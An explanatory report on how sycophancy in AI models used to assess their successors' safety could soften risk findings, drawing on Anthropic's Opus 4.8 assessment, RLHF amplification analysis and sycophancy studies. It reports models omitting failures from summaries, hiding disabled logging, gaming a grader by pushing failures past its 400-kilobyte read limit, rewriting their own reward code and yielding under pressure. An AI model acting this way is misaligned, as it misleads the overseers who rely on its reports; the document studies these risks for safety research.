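# Sycophantic reassurance in AI-written safety assessments of successor models

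## What the risk is and where AI systems enter safety assessment

AI developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before they release it, and they now use existing models for a good part of that testing. An existing model may read the new model's training records, hold test conversations with it, grade those conversations and comment on the draft safety report. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what its user or trainer wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. An assessing model with that tendency might give sycophantic reassurance, which means understating a risk because the reader would welcome a low estimate. The evidence for this in safety assessment is indirect so far, and comes from how models behave in related tasks and what developers disclose about the assessment work they give to models.

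Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, an engineer gives the current model a folder of test results and asks for a one-page summary for the release meeting, mentioning the date and adding that the numbers look great. Most of them do, but in one session the new model switched off a tool that was logging its actions, then left this out when it described its work. The summary mentions this near the bottom, under minor observations, as "one isolated instance of an overly broad configuration change". Nothing in that line is false, but an engineer who had read the session would probably have asked for another week of tests. The people in the meeting have only the summary, and the model is released on Thursday.

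In this invented case, the predecessor is the existing model that assesses the newer one and writes the summary, and the successor is the newer model. The meeting ends in a sign-off, which is the developer's decision that a new model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its capabilities, safety tests and risks. It can list results and leave the reader to draw conclusions. A safety case is more demanding because it must show, in a structured argument, how the evidence supports the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

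Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for giving answers people prefer, is a leading suspected cause of sycophancy. Usually, raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will pick, and developers use its scores to train the main model.

### The jobs a predecessor can hold

"Assessing a successor" covers at least six kinds of work, and a risk can shrink at a different point in each.

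| Job | What the predecessor does | How a risk could shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training transcripts | Reads and summarises the successor's behaviour during training | An odd episode gets a bland summary and no researcher opens it |
| Probing the successor | Invents scenarios, plays the user, fakes the tools | It eases off just as the successor starts to misbehave |
| Judging transcripts | Scores behaviour on a fixed scale | Borderline conduct gets the milder score |
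| Analysing results | Chooses comparisons and explains anomalies | A bad result becomes a fault in the test |
| Drafting the report | Turns findings into text | A serious finding goes in low down, in soft words |
| Reviewing the draft | Compares the text with the evidence | An omission passes without comment |

A judge model is a model that scores another model's behaviour or transcripts. In an automated behavioural audit, one model probes another over many conversations and a judge model scores the results.

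### Who assessed Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, is a real assessment that includes most of these jobs. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model arrived only six weeks after Claude Opus 4.7, with a card of 244 pages. Opus 4.7 did a lot of the work behind the card.

Anthropic first screened a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts from the successor's reinforcement-learning training. Tools running on Opus 4.7 summarised the transcripts, then rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Because the tools rated only the summaries, an episode that Opus 4.7 had described blandly would have been unlikely to score high. Several researchers reviewed summaries and related transcripts at many points in training.

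Opus 4.7 did not suppress all the bad news its screening turned up. In about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what would please a grader, at the expense of the task's real purpose. Anthropic calls the growth of this habit the most concerning trend in the model's training. It is harder to know how much Opus 4.7 passed over. Anthropic says experts spent over a hundred hours on the whole alignment assessment, and a hundred hours spread over even 200,000 transcripts is less than two seconds each.

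Anthropic next ran an audit in which two investigator models each pursued about 1,300 scenario descriptions, largely handwritten, for a total of about 2,600 sessions. One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. The other was a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.7, a version without the usual safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at drawing out misuse. An investigator could write the successor's instructions, play its users, invent the output of its tools, and rewind a conversation to try another line. Anthropic describes a separate judge model for scoring in its text, but attributes the scores to the investigator models in its chart captions.

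Anthropic also compared the two investigators. They generally agreed, and switching between them would not have reversed any significant result about which of two models behaved better. This is a useful check against one investigator being an outlier, but both were Claude models, and models from the same family may share errors.

Opus 4.7 was the only grader in a test of adherence to the "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. An investigator model built situations around 40 areas of the document and held about 25 conversations for each. Opus 4.7 scored the roughly 1,000 transcripts on 15 dimensions, from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment. Opus 4.8 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15. Opus 4.7 was also one of the models compared, so it graded its own conduct as well as its successor's.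 Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may carry the grader's biases, and that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. It does not think this explains much of the result.

The outside comparison also used Opus 4.7. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 4.8 with Petri, an open-source audit tool, on a smaller set of 346 scenarios. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 probed the model, then those two and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results, and their three scores were averaged. Two of the three judges came from other companies, which would at least limit the effect of any bias peculiar to Claude on the scores. The institute also ran its own tests and reported no instance of Opus 4.8 spontaneously compromising safety research.

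A version of Opus 4.7 therefore took part in the screening, the main audit, the constitution test and the Petri run. If Opus 4.7 tended to judge its successor generously, all four results could be too favourable, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent assessments would be.

Mythos Preview also reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment chapter for omissions and misrepresentations. The documented uses of existing models therefore include screening, probing, judging and reviewing a draft.

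### Analysis, drafting and the research around them

In Anthropic's account of its risk process, people analyse the results and write the report. Subject matter experts document the findings, colleagues give feedback, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's latest published risk analysis. They may well use Claude for parts of the analysis or the wording, as staff at an AI company do for most things, but this is a guess and not a documented role.

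AI models mostly do not yet analyse, draft and argue a successor's safety assessment from start to finish, but they may before long. METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. For many kinds of test, reading the results and writing a chapter about them would fit within that length, though length is only part of what makes such a chapter hard to write well.

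Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude now does, and *AI is now building AI* (Raj, September 2026) reports the results. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the model "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

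According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company says it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index raises the same concern as an AI-written safety report, because a model rated Claude's contribution for a company with an interest in the result. It isn't clear which way a sycophantic model would err, since a high number promotes the product and a low one reassures people who fear that humans are losing control of AI development. The rise since February is steep enough that the direction is probably right, but the 26% figure deserves less trust than its precision suggests.

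The index also gives no separate figure for safety assessment. The nearest clue is Raj's report that, during a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part driven by AI. So AI agents at Anthropic do a fair amount of safety work, which may include testing successors.

The company's monitoring of its own agents illustrates how few transcripts reach a person when an automated system sorts them. Mint reported that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, go to humans. An assessment before release gets closer attention than these routine checks on working agents, but both depend on correct sorting.

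Anthropic has used models in assessment since at least Claude Opus 4 in 2025, whose system card had chapters on automated behavioural audits and on behaviour in reinforcement learning. The practice continued after Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as its most aligned model to date on the automated behavioural audit, so a headline claim about a new model rested on audit scores. In the Petri run, outsiders used OpenAI's and Google's models as judges to test a rival's product. This doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind let their own models assess their successors, and it would be rash to treat Anthropic's arrangements as an industry norm.

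### Saints, sycophants and schemers

A safety report can be too optimistic without sycophancy. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among its reasons were a survey of model use with a small sample and coarse questions, and an argument that overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. These are ordinary mistakes, and a predecessor model can make them too. It can misread a log or miss a pattern too subtle for it to detect, and honestly arrive at a low estimate of the risk.

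The usual distinction between two kinds of dishonest reassurance, sycophantic and scheming, goes back to Ajeya Cotra. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares training a powerful model to a hiring problem. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must choose an adult to run it, without résumés or references, using whatever tests a child can think up. Some candidates are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for themselves. All of them can pass the child's tests, because the child sees only how they behave during the trial. Developers who train a model by rewarding its outward behaviour are in much the same position.

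If the predecessor model is a saint, it reports the disabled logging tool at the top of its assessment. A sycophant lists it under minor observations because the people in the meeting hope for good news. A schemer deliberately and secretly pursues a goal that the developers do not share, so what it writes depends on that goal. It might readily approve a successor that shares its goal, or exaggerate the faults of one that does not. It might also report the incident accurately to keep the developers' trust for when that trust is more useful.

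Cotra argues that sycophants may learn to lie, cover up bad news, and even tamper with the sensors people use to monitor events. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* later retells the analogy, with sycophants making the business look healthy to the child. Both descriptions fit a softened safety report. *New report*, the post announcing a study called *Scheming AIs*, says that careless human feedback is likely to reward models for faking good behaviour, but it counts models as schemers only if they fake it as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

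A sycophant's report should follow the reader's hopes, so if the engineer had asked for every reason to delay, the model might have put the logging incident at the top of the page. If the model had honestly misread the log, its reading would not have changed with the request. Some optimists whom Cotra describes propose using this tendency by rewarding a sycophantic model for pointing out another model's misconduct, so that its desire for approval would lead it to look for problems. The pessimists in her account doubt that this would work, because they expect most powerful models to be schemers, which do not care about approval and would rather cooperate with each other than inform on each other. How far a developer can rely on a predecessor to police its successor depends partly on which group is right.

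Punishing cover-ups may not stop them, even if the models are only sycophants. Cotra points out that when people discover a cover-up and punish it, the model may become a saint that corrects their mistakes, or it may learn to hide cover-ups better. If the model is capable enough, it is unclear how anyone would tell which had happened.

Cotra was describing hypothetical models that pursue approval single-mindedly. Present models are much milder, and the pilot users' feedback on Opus 4.8 that Anthropic lists in the card includes "mild sycophancy". Some of the optimists also find the analogy too anthropomorphic, since a model may have no lasting goals. But sycophantic reassurance doesn't require lasting goals. It requires only that a report's wording shift with what the reader would like to read, and in the case of the logging tool, a shift of a few words was enough.

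### What has to go wrong

Sycophantic reassurance can get a dangerous successor past a sign-off only if four conditions hold in the same assessment. Training on approval must have biased the predecessor towards welcome answers, the predecessor must be able to tell which verdict its audience wants, it must soften the report to match, and the decision-makers must rely on that report instead of the underlying evidence. The probability that all four hold is no higher than the probability of the least likely one, and a developer who reliably prevents any one of them blocks this route to a bad release.

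Almost every assistant model has gone through approval training. It is less certain whether this training leaves a tendency to please that is strong enough to affect a technical report, and the standard measurements are of limited help. In the audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. A model could score well by that definition because it is blunt with users about their business plans, and still be too lenient when assessing a successor that its developer hopes to release.

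A model can often tell which answer the person asking hopes for, as when an engineer calls the numbers great. Models may also guess at who will judge their work when nobody has given them such a cue. In one early training episode, Opus 4.8 was scheduling a social-media post for a business when it began reasoning about whether a grader would check the text for a particular hashtag, though nobody had told it that a grader existed. Anthropic found such cases mostly on bare test computers, where the setting hinted that the session was artificial.

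Models have also been found to soften their reports, at least when describing their own work. Anthropic gave its models transcripts of coding sessions that had partly failed, written as though the model had done the work itself, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral and others opened with a compliment on a job well done. None asked directly whether anything was wrong. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time. Mythos Preview left them out 27.6% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did nearly as badly. Anthropic relied on both of these models to find problems with Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview reviewed the draft of Opus 4.8's assessment and ran half of the audit. However, the test is simple, the sessions are short, and a model may summarize another model's failures more frankly than its own.

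While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found a case in which a model worked out what its grader could read and planned its output accordingly. The automated grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because tests were failing. The model opened the grader's script and found that it read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures outside that range. It had decided that the failing tests did not reflect the quality of its work, so its motive may have been impatience with a bad grader more than a wish to please. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

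Reliance on the report is the part of the risk that people control most, but it is also the hardest to avoid with this much evidence. Anthropic's researchers went back to the transcripts at many points during Opus 4.8's training. Once they opened an episode, a bland summary could no longer mislead them about it, but Opus 4.7's summaries and ratings helped them choose which episodes to open.

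## How training on approval teaches a model to give welcome answers

RLHF could teach a model to soften its safety reports even if no one asks for flattery. If raters favor agreeable answers slightly more than they should, training can amplify that bias into a strong tendency to give such answers.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

Developers commonly describe raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

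P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(rA−rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Suppose two reports describe the successor that switched off its logging tool. The frank report opens with the incident and has a quality score of 1.0. The soft report lists it under minor observations and has a quality score of 0.6. Raters who cared only about quality would choose the soft report about 40% of the time. But the actual raters also enjoy good news, and without noticing it they add 0.8 to the soft report's score, raising it to 1.4. They now choose the soft report about 60% of the time.

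The reward model is trained on which report won each comparison, without separate measures of quality and bonus. If the soft report wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting scores put it ln(600/400), or about 0.4, above the frank one. The reward model is predicting the raters' choices correctly, so more ratings of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes. If the model originally wrote the soft report 20% of the time, the share rises to 27% with β = 1, 65% with β = 5 and 93% with β = 10. Strong training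 therefore makes the model write the soft report nearly every time, even though the raters preferred it only three times in five.

The same analysis shows that training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(βr) across the original model's answers. Under weak pressure, this happens when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on how divided the model was before training. A model that almost never agreed changes little, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. If this carries over to safety reports, a predecessor would still report a flagrant failure plainly, and training would most affect borderline findings that it could honestly word in two ways.

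Shapira and colleagues also checked whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. Training with a single reward model can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority. However, the study used only questions with known answers, and questions about a successor's risk seldom have them.

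Raters may favour agreement out of kindness, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but if true, it would be a reason not to let a development team rate reports on its own model. Hiring more raters may not help much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who rate under the same conditions can share a bias, and checking whether they agree will not remove it.

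### The yes man

Economists studied the same problem in workplaces long before language models were trained on approval. Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993) considers a worker whose job is to find something out for a manager. The manager has no objective measure of the answer, so she judges the worker's report against her own impression of the truth. The worker has some idea of that impression and shades the report towards it. Stronger incentives make the worker investigate harder but also increase the reward for matching the manager, so a firm that wants honest reports may have to accept less effort.

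A simplified formula, much cruder than Prendergast's own model, shows the effect:

report = (1−λ) × own estimate + λ × the boss's presumed estimate

Here λ runs from 0, for a fully independent report, to 1, for a report that only repeats the boss's view. Suppose the predecessor's own estimate of the chance of a serious incident is 12%, and its estimate of the developer's expectation is 2%. With λ = 0.5 it reports 7%. If the developer's limit for release is 10%, the successor passes, though it would have failed on the predecessor's own estimate. The developer may even think 7% is unusually candid, because it is more than three times what she expected.

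A boss who knew λ and the presumed estimate could work backwards from the reported 7% to the original 12%. In practice she knows neither, so she can't tell an honest 7% from a 12% that was shaded down to 7%.

The comparison with Prendergast's worker is limited because the worker calculates what will please, while a model may simply have learned wording that raters liked. The formula also assumes that the model has its own estimate, separate from what it reports. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers some support for this, citing a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that the late layers of a model, close to the output, override facts the model has learned. But a judgement about risk is harder to locate than a stored fact, and some softened reports may have no accurate estimate behind them.

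### What the early experiments found

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each prompt contained a short biography, then a multiple-choice question on politics, philosophy or language research. One biography, quoted by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, described a 38-year-old computer science PhD candidate at MIT. The models tended to choose the answer that suited the person described, and larger models did so more. Most of the questions were matters of opinion, so it is difficult to say that a model gave a false answer to please the person.

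*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on free-form tasks, many of which had a right answer. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, it often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A hesitant wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis without comment, even though they could name the right poet if asked. In the test closest to safety assessment, the assistants gave feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. They praised the same text more when the user claimed to like it, and less when the user claimed to dislike it.

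Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published preference data to find out whether raters had taught models to give welcome answers. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no feature changed the probability that a rater would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

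The researchers then wrote convincing defences of 266 misconceptions and compared how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored them against corrections. It scored the defence above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the defence, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher almost half the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. A terse, accurate warning may therefore score lower than a well-written reassurance, especially on a subject the rater does not know well.

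Some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was trained on approval through reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed too. The reward model was still at fault, because one that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it away.

These experiments measured what models wrote but not how it affected readers, a common gap in the field. Batzner and colleagues found that none of the sycophancy studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the responses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did study human readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, though they looked at persuasion more broadly. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid people to judge the output, allowing three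 minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The judges had relevant experience, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after the approval training.

Training raised the share of output that the judges approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but the output's correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

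The trained models had become better at appearing correct. The question-answering model picked out favourable passages, invented evidence, and defended wrong answers more consistently than before. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests the judges had time to write. Its training had rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, a stand-in for how people check code in a hurry. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models misled people far less, so the problem was mostly what the reward measured. These models were small by today's standards and the judges had only minutes, but a manager reading a one-page summary before a release meeting may not have much longer.

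Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether mild dishonesty could lead to worse behaviour. They trained a model on a series of tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The model could earn reward on the early tasks through flattery or political agreement, but the later ones required more serious cheating. In a small share of trials, the trained model rewrote the code that set its own reward, which none of its training tasks had involved. Training it not to cheat on the early tasks made this rarer but did not stop it. Wen and colleagues object that such experiments build in the misbehaviour they study, because the rewards steer the model towards it and the model gets a hidden space in which to reason. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* shows that the progression is possible, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it.

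### Newer evidence on the causes

The simplest explanation, that raters like agreement and models learn to provide it, now looks too broad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user needed correcting. The team graded responses from three collections of human preferences. In the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had used, raters preferred the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with the rest tied on agreeableness. The gap was a little smaller in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous models, and almost vanished in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

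On false claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, but Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's data but doubled from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena.

These results weaken the claim that approval training must produce a sycophantic model, but the concern about safety reports remains, because a model can learn the wrong lesson from mostly correct ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that rewarding deserved agreement may still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. Most results in a typical safety assessment are probably reassuring, so raters would usually be right to reward good news. A model could learn from those ratings to report good news by habit, even about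 the one result that should have stopped the release.

Developers increasingly replace human raters with judge models, but the judges' instructions can reintroduce human bias. The Meta team asked a Claude model to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values, and trained it again on rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The gap was small, but it had grown throughout training and appeared for all 20 values. The team had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.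 Even so, a developer could make a model more sycophantic by asking for a harmless trait such as a supportive tone.

Training can also change how a model reasons. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion favoured for reasons other than the evidence. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to give models a habit, then told them to behave differently. The models often kept to the habit, and their written reasoning gave plausible excuses for ignoring the instruction and played down the harm. Most leading reasoning models could detect this motivated reasoning when they read it, but smaller judge models missed some of it and occasionally accepted the excuses.

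The settings in that study were simple, and none of them was a safety assessment. A similar habit in a predecessor would be a problem for a developer, because people often read a model's reasoning to check its conclusions. A model biased towards a low estimate might write a plausible paragraph arguing that the logging incident was probably a fault in the test environment. The reader might never learn that the model had reached the estimate first and produced the reasons afterwards.

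### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval training contributed to a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

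The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

Before launching a new model, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to it in sessions informally called "vibe checks". Some of them felt that this model was slightly off. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the other tests it ran before deployment tracked sycophancy either. The results of those tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI had to choose between these results and a few testers' impressions, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the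 wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well in it. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, but they had only a vague unease to weigh against the trial's numbers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems in the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics looked good. Three months later Georgetown Law noted that the company had not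 published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outside verification.

Users noticed this failure within days because the praise was absurd and many people saw it. A softened safety report could be harder to notice because it might have only a dozen readers, none of whom has seen the frank version.

### What training against flattery can miss

Developers also train models to be honest and to avoid flattery, so approval is not the only influence on their answers. This training can work. In the Meta study, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, so some developers have nearly eliminated it on that test. Progress is uneven even within one model. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures that the blogger Simon Willison quotes.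 The franker coding summaries of Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that reporting can improve too.

Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic by starting each conversation with a request for truthful answers, though a perfect judge of truth would have done much better. Another method is to subtract points for agreement. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start, without changing the rest of the reward. They have only proved this mathematically, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

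A penalty for agreement works only on what its detector catches. Suppose that 0.3 of the soft report's 0.8 bonus came from an opening compliment on an excellent set of results, and 0.5 from the way it buried the logging incident. If the detector catches only the compliment, the penalty lowers the soft report's score from 1.4 to 1.1, which still beats the frank report's 1.0. With β = 5, the trained model now writes the soft version 29% of the time instead of 65%. This is a large improvement, but the rate before training was 20%, so training has still made the reports softer. Compliments no longer raise the score, so anyone checking for flattery would conclude that the problem had gone.

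Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that detecting sycophancy is the hard part. Users often imply what they believe, and a response can support those beliefs through what it selects and emphasises, so neutrality is difficult to tell from mild endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector also teaches the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that a test for agreement or factual errors can miss responses that mislead through praise, framing or omission. They propose calling a response sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less faithful to the evidence. By that standard, a report can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence, and a grader would need to know the evidence to notice.

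Examining a model's internal activity may not get around this. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads that activity. The technique had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary approval training.

Honesty training works best when the rater can tell which answer is honest. If a user attributes a poem to the wrong poet, a rater can look up the right one and reward the correction. But careful raters could disagree about whether a disabled logging tool belongs at the top of a report or among the minor observations. When they do, their ratings may teach the model little beyond which version they prefer to read.

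## How a model learns which verdict is wanted, and how far that moves it

Training on ratings can give a model a general habit of writing what readers like. To slant a particular report, the model also needs some idea of what its reader hopes to find. In the yes-man formula, that idea is the boss's presumed estimate, and λ is how far the report moves towards it. A predecessor can infer this estimate from many things in its instructions and files. Researchers measure how far such cues move a model by changing the cue and keeping the facts the same.

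### Cues in the prompt, the files and the training data

An AI assessor could learn what its developer wants in at least six ways.

| Cue | What the assessor might see | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A release date | "We need this for Thursday's release meeting" | A finding that causes a delay is unwelcome |
| A stated hypothesis | "We expect to confirm that the new model is no riskier" | The expected answer is "no riskier" |
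| Staff messages | A searchable channel where colleagues discuss the launch | Who hopes for what, and how strongly |
| A request to soften a draft | "Can we make this paragraph less alarming?" | Milder wording will please |
| Repeated challenge | "Are you sure this is a blocker?" | The last answer was not the desired one |
| General knowledge | Nothing in the prompt, but plenty in the training data about AI companies | Developers usually want to ship |

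Most of these cues have a legitimate purpose. An assessor needs the release date to decide which tests to run first, and people who write test plans normally state what they expect. An agent may have good reason to search staff messages for an explanation of an odd log entry, and may come across the launch plans while doing so. A developer can withhold some of this information, but even from a bare folder of results, the model could use what it already knows about AI companies to guess that a developer who has spent months on a successor would like to release it.

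That guess may be wrong. A safety team that suspects a problem may hope the assessor will find it, and a sycophantic assessor might then exaggerate the risk. Exaggerating the risk is less dangerous than understating it, but the report would be no better as evidence.

### Three rounds of the same question

Suppose the engineer with the logging incident asks the predecessor for a verdict. The predecessor answers that the incident should block the release until someone finds out why the successor switched off the tool. She asks, "Are you sure this is a blocker?" It replies that the incident is serious but happened only once, and that the team could make it a high-priority follow-up. She asks again, and it suggests going ahead with extra monitoring. When she asks a third time, it agrees that the incident isn't a blocker and offers to move it to the list of known issues.

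The engineer gave no new facts in any round. If she had explained that the tool was a dummy and that the test instructions told the successor to switch it off, the same change of verdict would have been correct.

A bare challenge can still be evidence, depending on when she tends to make one. Suppose the predecessor puts the probability of a real blocker at 70%. If she is twice as likely to question a false alarm as a real blocker, her question should cut the odds from 70:30 to 35:30, a probability of 54%. If she questions every finding that threatens Thursday's release, her question is not evidence about the incident, and the figure should stay at 70%. Asking a second and third time should change little in either case, because she still has the same information.

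Small concessions add up over several rounds. Suppose the predecessor starts with a 12% chance of a serious incident, predicts that the developer expects 2%, and closes 30% of the remaining gap after each challenge. Its estimate falls to 9%, then 6.9%, then 5.4%. Over three rounds, a λ of 0.3 per round compounds to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If the limit is 10%, the successor passes after the first challenge. If the developer keeps only the final answer, the record won't show the original 12% estimate.

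### When the user pushes back or takes a side

Early assistants often gave way under this kind of questioning, as Claude 1.3 did in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, and they tended not to recover. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic behaviour persisted in 78.5% of cases, regardless of the context or the model. It tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. If a modern assessor behaved the same way, its first concession would matter most, because later rounds would seldom restore the original verdict.

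"Are you sure?" tests are easy to run and resemble what real users do, but Batzner and colleagues point out that they do not separate sycophancy from ordinary instability. A model that changes its answer when someone doubts it might also change it after a neutral request to check its work. Asking the opposite question would help distinguish the two. If the predecessor had called the incident minor and the engineer asked whether she could really ignore it, a sycophantic model should then rate the incident as more serious.

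A model can also shift its position without a direct challenge. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes long conversations with simulated users who appeared to have delusions. The models generally pushed back at first and suggested that the user seek help, but they became more encouraging after the user ignored this advice for a few turns. An engineer who ignores the predecessor's warning and carries on with the release notes might have a similar effect.

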